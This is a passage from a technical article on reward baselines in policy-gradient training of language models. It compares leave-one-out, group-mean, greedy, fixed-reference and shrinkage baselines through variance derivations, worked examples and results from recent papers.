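This is the leave-one-out advantage, with the 1/K factor that averages over the group. Researchers also credit a 2014 paper by Tim Salimans and David Knowles with an early form of the estimator. The name "leave-one-out baseline" appears in *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017), which adapted the baseline to models that produce output step by step. At a given step, two samples may have emitted different numbers of tokens, which makes their returns hard to compare. The paper therefore matched each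 sample with the others at the points where they had emitted the same number.

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, applied the idea to REINFORCE. Their model learned to propose short routes for the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. They sampled several routes per problem, where the common practice was to sample one, and used the lengths of the other routes as the baseline for each. This reached the same performance with less data. According to their conference poster, the part of the network that processes the problem also had to run only once for all the routes.

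A follow-up paper, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020), contains the formula that RLOO uses today. Kool and colleagues credited VIMCO for the baseline and said they knew of no recent work on such estimators that had compared against this simple version. They mainly studied an estimator that never draws the same sample twice. Its samples are not independent, so the plain leave-one-out formula fails. For example, a group of two from the two-response policy would always contain one good and one bad response, so the formula would return 0.5 every time, twice the true gradient. Kool and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the samples.

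Ahmadian and colleagues brought RLOO to language models in February 2024. The simplest baseline they considered was a running average of all rewards seen in training, which is the same for every prompt. RLOO instead makes a new estimate of each prompt's expected reward at every step. They found that RLOO outperformed PPO. DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO, with its group-mean baseline, also in February 2024.

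### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

The first version of *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) called the group-mean advantage "inherently biased". Its abstract claimed that the group-mean advantage systematically underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones. This claim would contradict the proof above if it meant that the gradient is biased beyond the common factor (k−1)/k.

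The theorem in the revised version is narrower. It covers rewards of 0 or 1 and compares the estimated advantage r_i − r̄ with the ideal advantage r_i − p, where p is the pass rate. The error is p − r̄, the same for every response in the group. The theorem considers only mixed groups, which contain at least one correct and one incorrect response. Among these, the average error is

- negative if p < ½,
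- zero if p = ½,
- positive if p > ½.

Yang and colleagues now state explicitly that the average error over all groups is zero. The bias they describe in their abstract is conditional on a group being non-degenerate, that is, mixed.

The theorem is correct, and the reason is simple. On a hard prompt, many groups contain only wrong responses and very few contain only right ones. Looking only at mixed groups removes mostly low averages, so the remaining averages are too high. The average of r̄ over mixed groups is

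(p − p^k) / (1 − p^k − (1−p)^k).

With a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, the group mean averages 0.176 across mixed groups, so the average error is −0.076. The error is negative in every mixed group because even one correct response makes the group mean 0.125, which is above the pass rate. The average error is much smaller for pass rates nearer 0.5, and is only −0.006 at a pass rate of 0.4.

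According to a corollary, correct responses to hard prompts get too small an advantage in mixed groups. At p = 0.1 and k = 8, the ideal advantage is 0.9 and the average estimate is 0.7875, or 7/8 of the ideal, so almost all of the shortfall comes from including the response in its own baseline. The average leave-one-out advantage for the same responses differs from 0.9 only in the seventh decimal place. The factor 7/8 applies to prompts of every difficulty, so this shortfall does not put hard prompts at a disadvantage.

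Errors in the advantages also do not carry over directly to the gradient. A uniform group, in which all responses are correct or all are wrong, has only zero advantages and contributes nothing. If m = 1 − p^k − (1−p)^k is the probability of a mixed group, the RLOO gradient satisfies

g = m · (average estimate in mixed groups) + (1 − m) · 0.

The average estimate in mixed groups is therefore g/m, which has the right direction but is too long by a factor of 1/m. The extra length exactly offsets the groups that contribute nothing. For the two-response policy, mixed groups of two give an estimate of 0.5 and occur half of the time, so the overall average is 0.25.

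*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that keeping only mixed groups amplifies the advantages of incorrect responses to hard prompts more than those of correct ones, so the policy mostly learns to avoid its observed mistakes. The claim about amplification is correct. Conditioning on mixed groups multiplies the average advantage of correct responses by 1/(1 − p^(k−1)) and that of incorrect ones by 1/(1 − (1−p)^(k−1)). At p = 0.1 and k = 8, these factors are almost exactly 1 and 1.92.

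But the share of correct responses also changes, from 10% of all samples on this prompt to 18% of those in mixed groups. Since the advantages in every group sum to zero, the total push up on correct responses always equals the total push down on incorrect ones. Removing groups in which both totals are zero does not change this.

### What changes when uniform groups are replaced?

Conditioning on mixed groups can matter when an algorithm discards the other groups and replaces them. *DAPO* (2025), a training system built on GRPO, does this with "dynamic sampling", which keeps drawing prompts and sampling groups until the batch contains only mixed ones. The stated reason is that uniform groups shrink the batch's gradient and make it noisier.

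Uniform groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured pass rates.

The effect of replacement depends on where the new group comes from. Suppose that half of the prompts have a pass rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.1, and that the algorithm uses RLOO advantages with groups of eight. The probability of a mixed group is 0.99 for the first kind of prompt and 0.57 for the second, or 0.78 on average. Compared with plain RLOO, each prompt's expected contribution to the batch gradient is multiplied as follows:

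| Treatment of a uniform group | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in the batch and contributes zero | 1 | 1 |
| A group from a newly drawn prompt replaces it | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| A new group from the same prompt replaces it | 1.01 | 1.76 |

With newly drawn prompts, as in DAPO, a prompt enters the batch with a frequency proportional to m and contributes g/m on average when it does. The m cancels, so every prompt's average contribution is scaled by the same factor, which is 1/0.78 = 1.28 here and would be about 1.8 on Big-Math. Discarding therefore lengthens the average step but does not change its direction. The factor changes during training with the share of uniform groups, which amounts to changing the learning rate.

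If training instead retries the same prompt until it produces a mixed group, every prompt appears equally often. The factor 1/m then remains and gives hard and very easy prompts more weight. At a pass rate of 0.01, the factor would be about 13.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO's replacement biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty. In the example, 64% of the groups in the filled batch come from prompts with a pass rate of 0.5, but so did 64% of the mixed groups before replacement, and the policy learned nothing from the uniform ones. The objection is stronger as a point about wasted computation. At a pass rate of 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and drawing other prompts does not help the policy learn from the hard one. *Reinforce-Ada* instead spends more samples on hard prompts.

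Yang and colleagues propose a correction called HA-DW, which multiplies each advantage by a weight. The weight depends on how far the group's average reward is from a running estimate of the policy's overall accuracy. On harder prompts, where the group's average is below this estimate, HA-DW strengthens the advantages of correct responses and weakens those of incorrect ones. On easier prompts it does the reverse.

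With rewards of 0 or 1, a prompt's expected gradient already points in the right direction, so weighting such as HA-DW's can only change how much the prompt counts. The average score function is ∇p/p for correct responses and −∇p/(1−p) for incorrect ones, where p is the pass rate, and both lie along ∇p. If the running estimate is 0.5, groups have eight responses and the method's overall scale is 1, HA-DW multiplies the expected gradient by about 1.3 at pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and by 1.01 at 0.5. It therefore gives more weight to both very hard and very easy prompts.

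Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and a third group method, GSPO, on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose in all nine combinations of method and model, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. For GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, it rose from 46.5% to 48.7%, or to 47.8% when a fixed threshold of 0.5 replaced the running estimate. On MATH500, one of the benchmarks, this model gained 3.4 points on the hardest problems and changed little on the others. These results are evidence that weighting prompts by difficulty can help, but they do not show that the original gradient was biased.

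## Which baseline leaves less noise in the gradient?

A fixed reference response and a leave-one-out baseline both leave the average gradient unchanged, so they differ only in how widely single estimates scatter around it. The usual measure of this noise is the variance of the gradient estimate ĝ, summed over all parameters:

Var(ĝ) = E‖ĝ − g‖² = E‖ĝ‖² − ‖g‖²,

where g = ∇J is the true gradient for the prompt and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. An unbiased baseline has no effect on ‖g‖², so the least noisy baseline is the one with the smallest second moment, E‖ĝ‖².

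### The best baseline for a single response

Take one sampled response with reward r and score function s, and a fixed baseline b. The second moment of the estimate is

E‖(r − b)s‖² = E[r²‖s‖²] − 2b · E[r‖s‖²] + b² · E‖s‖².

This is a parabola in b. With F = E‖s‖² and b* = E[r‖s‖²] / F, completing the square gives

E‖(r − b)s‖² = E‖(r − b*)s‖² + (b − b*)² · F.

The gradient is least noisy when the baseline is b*, the average reward with each response weighted by ‖s‖², the squared norm of its score function. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) also derives this baseline for whole responses. Responses with large score functions move the parameters most, so it matters most that their advantages are small. Any other baseline adds noise equal to its squared distance from b*, multiplied by F.

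*DORA* (2026), which describes a system for large-scale reinforcement learning, splits the same quantity into two parts:

b* = V + Cov(r, ‖s‖²) / F.

The prompt value V is the best baseline only if the size of the score function is uncorrelated with the reward. Computing their covariance would require a separate gradient norm for each response, which training code doesn't normally calculate, so most methods try to estimate V.

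If the baseline is random but independent of the response, (b − b*)² becomes its average over the baseline's draws:

E(b − b*)² = (E[b] − b*)² + Var(b).

A stored reference adds noise only when its reward differs from b*. A reference freshly sampled from the policy has the right average reward, V, but adds its own variance, σ². RLOO reduces that variance by averaging several such references.

### The noise in RLOO

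Let a_i = r_i − V be the advantage that response i would have if V were known. Since V cancels in r_i − b_i, the leave-one-out advantage is a_i minus the average of the other a_j. The RLOO estimate is then

ĝ = (1/k) · Σ a_i s_i − (1/(k(k−1))) · Σ a_j s_i,

where the sum containing a_j s_i runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j.

The sum of a_i s_i is the estimate we would get by using the exact V as the baseline. Its variance is (B − G)/k, where B = E‖(r − V)s‖² and G = ‖∇J‖². The sum over pairs is the error from estimating V, and it has mean zero. It is also uncorrelated with the sum of a_i s_i, because every product of a term from one sum and a term from the other contains a factor that has mean zero and is independent of the rest.

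Most products vanish for the same reason when we square the sum over pairs. Two kinds remain for each ordered pair:

- a_j s_i multiplied by itself, which averages σ²F;
- a_j s_i multiplied by a_i s_j, which averages G.

There are k(k−1) ordered pairs, and the squared factor in front of the sum is 1/(k²(k−1)²), so

Var(RLOO) = (B − G)/k + (σ²F + G)/(k(k−1)).

For the policy with two equally likely responses, F and σ² are both 0.25, and B and G are both 0.0625. For groups of two, the formula gives 0 + 0.125/2 = 0.0625. This agrees with the earlier count, in which the estimate was either 0 or 0.5 and so always differed from the true gradient by 0.25, the square of which is 0.0625.

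The extra noise from not knowing the true value function V falls roughly as 1/k², where k is the group size, while the rest of the noise falls only as 1/k. This is why Zhou and colleagues find that, in large samples, the group estimate is equivalent to that of an oracle with access to V.

### How close must a fixed reference be?

Now suppose that all k trained responses share one reference whose reward is off from the prompt value by d = r_ref − V. If score size is uncorrelated with reward, then b* = V and the variance is

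Var(fixed) = (B − G)/k + d²F/k.

Both variances contain (B − G)/k, so the fixed reference is less noisy than RLOO when

d² < (σ² + G/F) / (k − 1).

The ratio G/F can't exceed σ². This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the true gradient is the average of (r − V)s. The break-even distance therefore lies between σ/√(k−1) and √2 · σ/√(k−1):

| Group size k | Break-even distance from V |
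|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00σ to 1.41σ |
| 4 | 0.58σ to 0.82σ |
| 8 | 0.38σ to 0.53σ |
| 16 | 0.26σ to 0.37σ |
| 64 | 0.13σ to 0.18σ |

The lower figure is probably more relevant for language models. In *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and estimated that the gradient noise was 13,000 to 17,000 times the squared gradient, depending on the method. Those figures cover a mix of prompts whose gradients partly cancel, so the ratio for a single prompt is likely smaller. But the ratio would have to be about a thousand times smaller before G made much difference to the break-even distance.

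In the running example, we can treat the four samples' average and standard deviation as V and σ. The reference for prompt A scores 0.1 below V, with σ = 0.163, and the reference for prompt B scores 1 above V, with σ = 1.63. Both are 0.61σ from V, close to break-even for groups of four, although B's distance is ten times A's. If the reference for B had scored −5, it would have been 2.4σ from V, and the gradient would have been much noisier than with RLOO.

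The comparison becomes simpler if score size is fully independent of reward, so that B = σ²F, and G is negligible. The noise per trained response, meaning k times the variance, is then

- RLOO: σ²F · k/(k − 1),
- fixed reference: (σ² + d²)F.

With rewards of 0 or 1, V is the pass rate p and σ² is p(1 − p). A correct reference solution has d = 1 − p, which gives noise of (1 − p)F. This is less than RLOO's noise only if p > 1 − 1/k. A wrong reference has a reward of 0, so subtracting it leaves the sampled rewards unchanged, and this is less noisy than RLOO only if p < 1/k. With groups of eight, RLOO is less noisy than either reference for pass rates between 12.5% and 87.5%.

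### When score size and reward are related

The average reward can be far from the optimal baseline even when a policy has only two responses. Suppose the good response has reward 1 and probability p = 0.25, and the bad one has reward 0. In the logistic parametrization, s is 0.75 for the good response and −0.25 for the bad one. The good response is a third as likely, but its squared score is nine times as large, so it has three times the weight in b*. The optimal baseline is therefore 0.75, while the average reward is 0.25.

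| Baseline | Its value | Noise per trained response, in units of F |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | 0 | 0.56 |
| Leave-one-out average, k = 8 | 0.25 on average | 0.30 |
| Exact average reward | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correct reference | 1 | 0.06 |
| Optimal baseline | 0.75 | 0 |

At b = 0.75, both possible estimates equal the true gradient of 0.1875, so there is no noise, and all the noise in the other figures comes from the baseline. The correct reference response's reward is 1.7σ from the average, far beyond the break-even distance for groups of eight. But using it as the baseline still gives a fifth as much noise as RLOO and a quarter as much as using the exact V.

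Li and colleagues studied this kind of policy, a two-armed bandit, to find out when ReMax's greedy baseline reduces noise compared with using raw rewards. For a good response with reward r₁ and probability p, and a bad one with reward r₂, the optimal baseline is

b* = (1 − p) · r₁ + p · r₂,

so each reward is weighted by the probability of the *other* response. A baseline b reduces noise if it is closer to b* than zero is. For positive rewards, this means b < 2b*.

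When p is below ½, the greedy response is the bad one, and r₂ always satisfies this condition. When p is above ½, the greedy response is the good one, and r₁ satisfies it only if

p < ½ + r₂ / (2(r₁ − r₂)).

This is the threshold in the paper's proof. The proposition in the main text has r₁ in the numerator instead. That must be a mistake, because the threshold would then always be above 1, yet according to the discussion below the proposition, the greedy baseline can increase the variance.

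Using the expected reward as the baseline doesn't always reduce noise either. Li and colleagues credit Peter Dayan with showing this in 1991, and they restate his condition as

p < ⅔ + r₂ / (3(r₁ − r₂)).

The proposition assumes positive rewards, but its argument extends to a good reward of 1 and a bad reward of 0. In that case, the average reward reduces noise up to a pass rate of ⅔, while the greedy baseline never reduces it. Below a pass rate of ½, the greedy reward is 0, which is the same as having no baseline. Above ½, it is 1, which is farther from b* than 0 is. At p = 0.75, for example, the greedy baseline raises the noise from 0.06F to 0.56F. Li and colleagues suggest that extra noise at this stage may even be useful, because it slows training when the policy is at risk of over-optimizing the reward.

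Both thresholds depend on the per-prompt offset, because they compare each baseline with raw rewards. If we add 10 to both rewards, so that r₁ = 11 and r₂ = 10, the greedy baseline reduces noise at every p. The comparison between a greedy response and the average reward doesn't depend on the offset. In the two-response case, the average is always closer to b*.

A language model has many correct and many incorrect responses to each prompt, so reward and score size need not be related in this way. Response length is a more plausible link between them. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) assumes that the gradients of different tokens are nearly orthogonal and similar in size. Under these assumptions, ‖s‖² is proportional to the number of tokens, and b* becomes an average reward weighted by response length.

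Suppose that half of a policy's responses are correct, with 1,000 tokens each, and the other half are wrong, with 3,000 tokens each. The length-weighted average reward is 0.25, compared with a plain average of 0.5. A wrong reference and the exact average are equally far from b*, so each leaves noise of 0.25F. A correct reference, which was best in the two-response case, is worst here and leaves 0.75F. We therefore have no general reason to prefer a high or low reference unless we know how score size varies with reward.

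The average reward is a sensible compromise. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, show that the optimal baseline can be arbitrarily better than the value function, as it is in the two-response case. But in their tests, which covered toy problems and deep reinforcement learning but not language models, the value function usually reduced variance about as well.

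### Comparing equal budgets

The break-even distances leave out the compute needed to produce the reference, which is almost none for a stored response. A greedy response takes as long to generate as a sampled one, so the fair comparison for ReMax is with RLOO in groups of two. Both generate two responses per prompt, but ReMax trains on only one.

If score size is independent of reward, the noise per prompt is

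- ReMax: (σ² + d²)F − G,
- RLOO with k = 2: σ²F.

The estimation error in RLOO's baseline doubles the noise per response, but training on twice as many responses cancels this increase. For the same number of generated responses, ReMax has less noise only by G, which is tiny, even if the greedy reward equals V exactly. A small error in ReMax's baseline is therefore enough to remove its advantage.

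It does save a training pass. With t_gen for generation and t_back for a training pass, as before, ReMax takes 2 · t_gen + t_back per prompt and RLOO takes 2 · t_gen + 2 · t_back, so ReMax can process more prompts in the same time. Ignoring G and the differences between prompts' true gradients, ReMax has less noise for a given amount of time if

d² / σ² < t_back / (2 · t_gen + t_back).

In Li and colleagues' timings for Llama-2-7B with all data in GPU memory, ReMax took 9.2 seconds per batch for generation and 4.0 seconds for the training pass, so d must be below 0.55σ. With optimizer data in the slower CPU memory, the times were 10.4 and 14.0 seconds, and the limit is 0.76σ. If generation takes ten times as long as a training pass, as it might for long reasoning, the limit falls to 0.22σ.

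If rewards are 0 or 1 and the greedy response is correct exactly when the pass rate is above 50%, the 0.55σ limit implies that ReMax is more efficient than RLOO for pass rates above about 77% or below about 23%. Between those rates, RLOO is more efficient, even in groups of two.

RLOO's advantage grows with group size, because each added sample improves the baseline of every other response. With groups of eight and the same timings, RLOO has 26% less noise for a given amount of time than ReMax would have with a perfect baseline, or 10% less with optimizer data in CPU memory.

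But larger groups also leave room for fewer prompts in a batch. If H is the variance of the true gradient between prompts and N the total number of responses, the batch variance is

[k · H + (B − G) + (σ²F + G)/(k − 1)] / N,

with B, G and σ²F now averaged over prompts. It is lowest at

k = 1 + √((σ²F + G) / H).

In their work on U-statistics, Gong and colleagues likewise find that the optimal group size depends on the ratio between these two sources of variance. N drops out of the formula, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the best group size does not depend on the training budget. The quantities inside the square root can still change as the policy learns.

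### Frozen references fall behind

A stored reference may start close to V, but V rises as the policy improves. In the earlier example, the rewards on prompt B rise by 4, which leaves the stored reference 3 below V, or 1.8σ. If B = σ²F and G is negligible, the noise per trained response is then 11.7F with the stored reference, compared with 3.6F for RLOO in groups of four.

Averaging many stored responses doesn't prevent this. Suppose a developer knows that the frozen model's pass rate on a problem is exactly 30%. A fixed baseline of 0.3 initially leaves less noise in the gradient than RLOO does at any group size. Once the policy's pass rate reaches 49%, RLOO with groups of eight leaves less noise. At 80%, the fixed baseline leaves more than twice as much noise as RLOO with groups of eight.

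Developers can correct stored values for this drift. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, sample responses from the reference policy before training and use their rewards to predict how the pass rate on each prompt will change. The prediction assumes that the policy moves along the family of optimal policies for the KL-penalized objective. If the frozen model's pass rate is p₀ and the penalty strength is β, the predicted pass rate is

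p₀ · e^(1/β) / (p₀ · e^(1/β) + 1 − p₀).

This adds the same amount, 1/β, to the log odds of success on every prompt. A pass rate of 30% becomes 54% when 1/β is 1 and 76% when it is 2. At each step, BASIS chooses the β whose predictions best fit the batch's rewards. It also refines each prompt's estimate with a weighted average of the rewards on other prompts. The selected β generally falls during training, as we'd expect if the policy is moving away from the frozen model.

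Gong, Xu and colleagues tested the estimates on an intermediate checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the average of 256 responses per prompt as the true value. BASIS generated one new response per prompt. Its squared error was 69% lower than that of REINFORCE++, which uses the batch's average reward as the baseline for every prompt, and lower than that of GRPO or RLOO with eight responses. Stored rewards can therefore give a more accurate estimate than a fresh group if they are corrected for the policy's progress. Choosing β on the current batch has a small flaw, because it makes each baseline depend slightly on the response it is applied to. The paper describes a variant that uses the previous batch instead.

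An outdated reference can also cause bias when the samples come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. Large systems often generate text with separate software whose token probabilities differ slightly from those in training. To correct for this, they weight each sample by a probability ratio, usually capped. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that with the cap, the weighted score function no longer averages to zero, so adding a constant to the rewards changes the average update. With one ratio per response, a leave-one-out baseline removes the effect of the constant because the baseline's average is exactly the sampled responses' expected reward. A fixed reference leaves an error proportional to its distance from that expected reward. With a separate capped ratio for each token, even a group baseline is generally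 biased unless the algorithm also subtracts the average of the weighted score function.

### How much noise can a better baseline remove?

If score size is independent of reward and G is negligible, 1/k of RLOO's noise comes from error in its baseline. A perfect estimate of V would therefore remove 50% of the noise for groups of two, 25% for groups of four and 12.5% for groups of eight. A baseline would have to use the relation between reward and score size to remove more.

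Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, improve the estimate of V by combining two averages:

b = (1 − λ) · (leave-one-out average for the prompt) + λ · (average reward on the other prompts).

Neither average contains the reward of the response being scored. This is a shrinkage baseline, because it pulls each prompt's noisy average toward that of the batch. For large batches, the best weight is close to

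λ = v / (τ² + v), with v = (average σ²) / (k − 1),

where τ² is the variance of V between prompts. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues estimate both quantities from the rewards on the other prompts in the batch, so the method has no new settings to tune.

Suppose again that half of the prompts have a pass rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.1. The average σ² is 0.17 and τ² is 0.04. For groups of two, λ is 0.81, and shrinkage would reduce the gradient noise by about 40% if F is the same for all prompts. For groups of eight, λ is 0.38 and the reduction is only about 5%. If a reward model's average score varies widely between prompts, τ² is large and the baseline stays close to RLOO's.

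To measure the effect directly, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues generated 256 responses to each of 128 mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Base and treated the resulting gradient as the true one. They then estimated it from small batches of 64 problems:

| Responses per prompt | Reduction in gradient error compared with RLOO | Largest reduction possible with a perfect estimate of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
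| 4 | 8.6% | 25% |
| 8 | 5.7% | 12.5% |

In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four responses per prompt, a weight of 0.4 reduced the variance by 14.7% on one type of logic puzzle, 11.8% on a number puzzle, and 5.3% on a mixture of the two.

The paper also reports reductions of 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% during training. The largest exceeds even the limit for groups of two, so a more accurate estimate of V is unlikely to explain it alone. These figures compare separate training runs, whose policies diverge, and a policy that has learned more can have less variable rewards. The tests that hold the policy fixed are better evidence about the baseline itself.

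The reductions may still be worthwhile, since they require negligible extra computation. When Zeng, Zhou and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, the shrinkage baseline had the highest final accuracy of six baselines at each group size, averaged over five runs. It led the next best by 0.4 points with two responses, 0.9 with four and 0.6 with eight.

Huang and colleagues instead estimate b* itself. Their baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses in the group, weighted by their squared score norms, with the KL penalty counted as part of the reward. They measured noise relative to the squared gradient, so that multiplying all advantages by a constant would not affect the result:

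| Method | Noise divided by squared gradient |
|---|---|
| PPO | 17,400 |
| RLOO | 16,700 |
| ReMax | 16,300 |
| GRPO | 14,300 |
| Estimated optimal baseline | 13,400 |

The estimated optimal baseline's figure is 20% below RLOO's and 18% below ReMax's, but these figures are also averages over separate training runs that differ in more than the baseline. With equal group sizes, the constant factor between RLOO's and GRPO's baselines cannot affect this ratio, so GRPO's lower figure must come from its division by the standard deviation, differences between the trained policies, or some other part of the setup.

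## Can the baseline matter if the expected gradient is the same?

Two baselines with the same expected gradient can still lead to different policies. An unbiased estimate has the right average for a single update of a fixed policy, but training takes many steps of finite size, and each step changes which responses the policy samples next. The unbiasedness proof also assumes fresh samples from the current policy, but many training systems reuse older ones.

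### The signs of the advantages

If a reference response scores below every sample, all advantages are positive, and the update reinforces every sampled response. This happened on prompt B once the policy had improved past the stored reference, and it can happen with a frozen average such as PVPO's. If the reference scores above every sample, all advantages are negative. Group advantages always sum to zero, so they include both signs unless all the rewards are equal.

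Consider a policy with three equally likely responses, whose rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. Each response has its own parameter, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to e^logit. With a learning rate of 1, a step on one sampled response raises its logit, relative to the other two, by exactly its advantage. The policy's expected reward starts at 0.5 and moves to the following values:

| Baseline | Best response sampled | Middle response sampled | Worst response sampled | Average |
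|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.553 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.555 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.523 |

With a baseline of −1, sampling the worst response raises its probability from 33% to 58%. With a baseline of 2, sampling the best response lowers its probability to 16%. The gradients are equally noisy with these two baselines, since both are 1.5 away from the optimal baseline of 0.5. The average expected reward after the update still differs between them, because expected reward is not linear in the logits. A linear estimate from the expected gradient is 0.556 for all three baselines, and the differences would shrink with a smaller learning rate.

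With groups of two, RLOO raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.66 if it draws the best and worst responses, to 0.55 if it draws the best and middle, and to 0.54 if it draws the middle and worst. If the two rewards tie, the expected reward stays at 0.5. No group lowers this policy's expected reward, but some groups can lower it for some other policies.

### Equal noise, different outcomes

After a step with the low baseline, the policy mostly repeats the response it has just sampled. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls this committal behaviour. The paper studies bandits, where a policy repeatedly chooses among a few actions, much like a language model with one prompt and a few possible responses. To rule out variance as an explanation, it compares baselines at equal distances above and below the optimal baseline b*.

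One of their bandits had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chose the best action only 0.6% of the time. They trained the policy with the natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides each advantage by the probability of the sampled action. With a baseline of b* + ½, all 15 runs reached the best action. With b* and with b* − ½, some runs settled on the action worth 0.7.

Chung and colleagues proved that the baseline that minimizes gradient variance, b*, can fail in this way. It can lie below 0.7, and then sampling the second-best action reinforces that action. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives only the best action a positive advantage. Every natural-gradient step then makes the best action more likely, and the policy converges to it with probability 1, even though the gradient is noisier.

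The risk can be large even with two actions. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, the policy starts with a 10% chance of choosing the better action, the baseline is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. By the paper's bound, the policy has at least a 31% chance of never sampling the better action.

These failures depend on the natural gradient. Chung and colleagues proved that with the ordinary gradient, a two-action policy converges to the better action whatever the baseline, though convergence may take very long. In one of their multi-step tests with the ordinary gradient, higher baselines kept the policy more random and lowered its return. Language models usually train with Adam-type optimizers, which rescale each parameter's gradient separately, so neither result applies directly to them.

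Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* why the prompt value V is a safe baseline for the natural gradient. Suppose a policy samples the same mediocre response t times in a row. With positive rewards and no baseline, the response's logit grows in proportion to t and the probability of sampling anything else falls exponentially, so the policy may never try another response. With V as the baseline, the advantage shrinks as the response comes to dominate, because V approaches that response's own reward. The probability of sampling something else then falls no faster than 1/t, which is slow enough that the policy will eventually try another response.

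The variance is unbounded in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Reaching the best response can also take a long time. In a simulation with 20 responses, the policy started with an 88% chance of choosing a response with a reward of 0.95 and needed about 8 million steps to move to the best one, with a reward of 0.97.

With a group baseline, a response gets no reinforcement when it fills the whole group, because every advantage is then zero. But if a fixed reference scores below the dominant response, that response keeps a positive advantage no matter how often the policy repeats it.

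### When the samples come from an older policy

Generating responses is expensive, so training systems often take several steps on the same batch or generate responses in parallel with training. The samples then come from an older policy μ, while the update uses the score function of the current policy π. For a policy with one logit per response, the expected change in the logit of response y is proportional to

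μ(y) · (r(y) − b) − (V_μ − b) · π(y),

where V_μ is the expected reward of the older policy. If μ = π, the terms containing b cancel. Otherwise the baseline changes the average update. When b is below V_μ, the second term holds back responses that are already likely. When b is above V_μ, it favours them, and the policy can collapse onto a single response that need not be the best.

Suppose the older policy gives an excellent response with reward 1 10% of the time, a good one with reward 0.8 50% of the time, and a bad one with reward 0 40% of the time, so V_μ = 0.5. If training reuses such samples indefinitely with b = 0, the policy settles at 20% excellent and 80% good responses, for an expected reward of 0.84. With b = 0.5, the logit of the good response grows three times as fast as that of the excellent one because the good response is more common. The policy ends up giving only the good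 response, with a reward of 0.8, and new samples from it would not include the excellent one.

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) recommend a lower baseline for old samples because, they argue, the policy learns more from the successes in these samples than from the failures. They proved that the policy improves if the baseline is below the expected reward, V_μ, and tested the idea on bandits and on language models for reasoning. A group mean equals V_μ on average, which is exactly at this threshold. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes the same method with the sign reversed, as a raised baseline that puts more weight on failures.

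Lowering the baseline amounts to adding imitation. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that subtracting δ from the group mean adds δ times the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the sampled responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that a negative baseline pulls the policy towards the one that produced the samples and a positive baseline pushes it away. Negative advantages are dangerous in off-policy training because it can keep lowering a response's probability without limit, whereas with fresh samples the response would soon stop appearing.

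*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the lowered baseline with GRPO on old samples. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.4% with the lowered baseline and 46.4% with GRPO. The lowered baseline did better on four of them, including MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but worse on the three sets of competition problems. The two methods differ in more than their baselines, so this is only weak evidence that lowering the baseline helps.

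If each sample were weighted by its uncapped probability ratio π(y)/μ(y), the choice of baseline would no longer affect the expected gradient. But for long texts this ratio is a product of many token ratios and varies enormously.

A KL penalty offers another solution. At the optimum of the penalized objective, every response has the same penalized reward, r − β · log(π/π_ref). Cao and colleagues point out that a group mean of *penalized* rewards then equals this common value, so every advantage is zero and the optimal policy is a stationary point, whichever policy produced the samples. The penalized reward of a single reference response would also work as the baseline, but its raw reward generally would not.

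### How clipping interacts with the sign

PPO and GRPO limit how far repeated steps on one batch can move the policy. They stop raising the probability of a response with a positive advantage once its probability ratio π/μ exceeds a limit such as 1.2, and stop lowering the probability of one with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below a limit such as 0.8. The baseline affects the sign of the advantage, so it helps determine which samples stop contributing to the update.

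Take the policy with a good response worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, each with probability ½ when the batch was sampled. After some steps on that batch, the good response has a probability of 65%. Its ratio is 1.3, and the bad response's ratio is 0.7:

| Baseline | Good response | Bad response | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Positive advantage, clipped | Negative advantage, clipped | 0 |
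| −1 | Positive advantage, clipped | Positive advantage, active | −0.23 |
| 2 | Negative advantage, active | Negative advantage, clipped | −0.23 |

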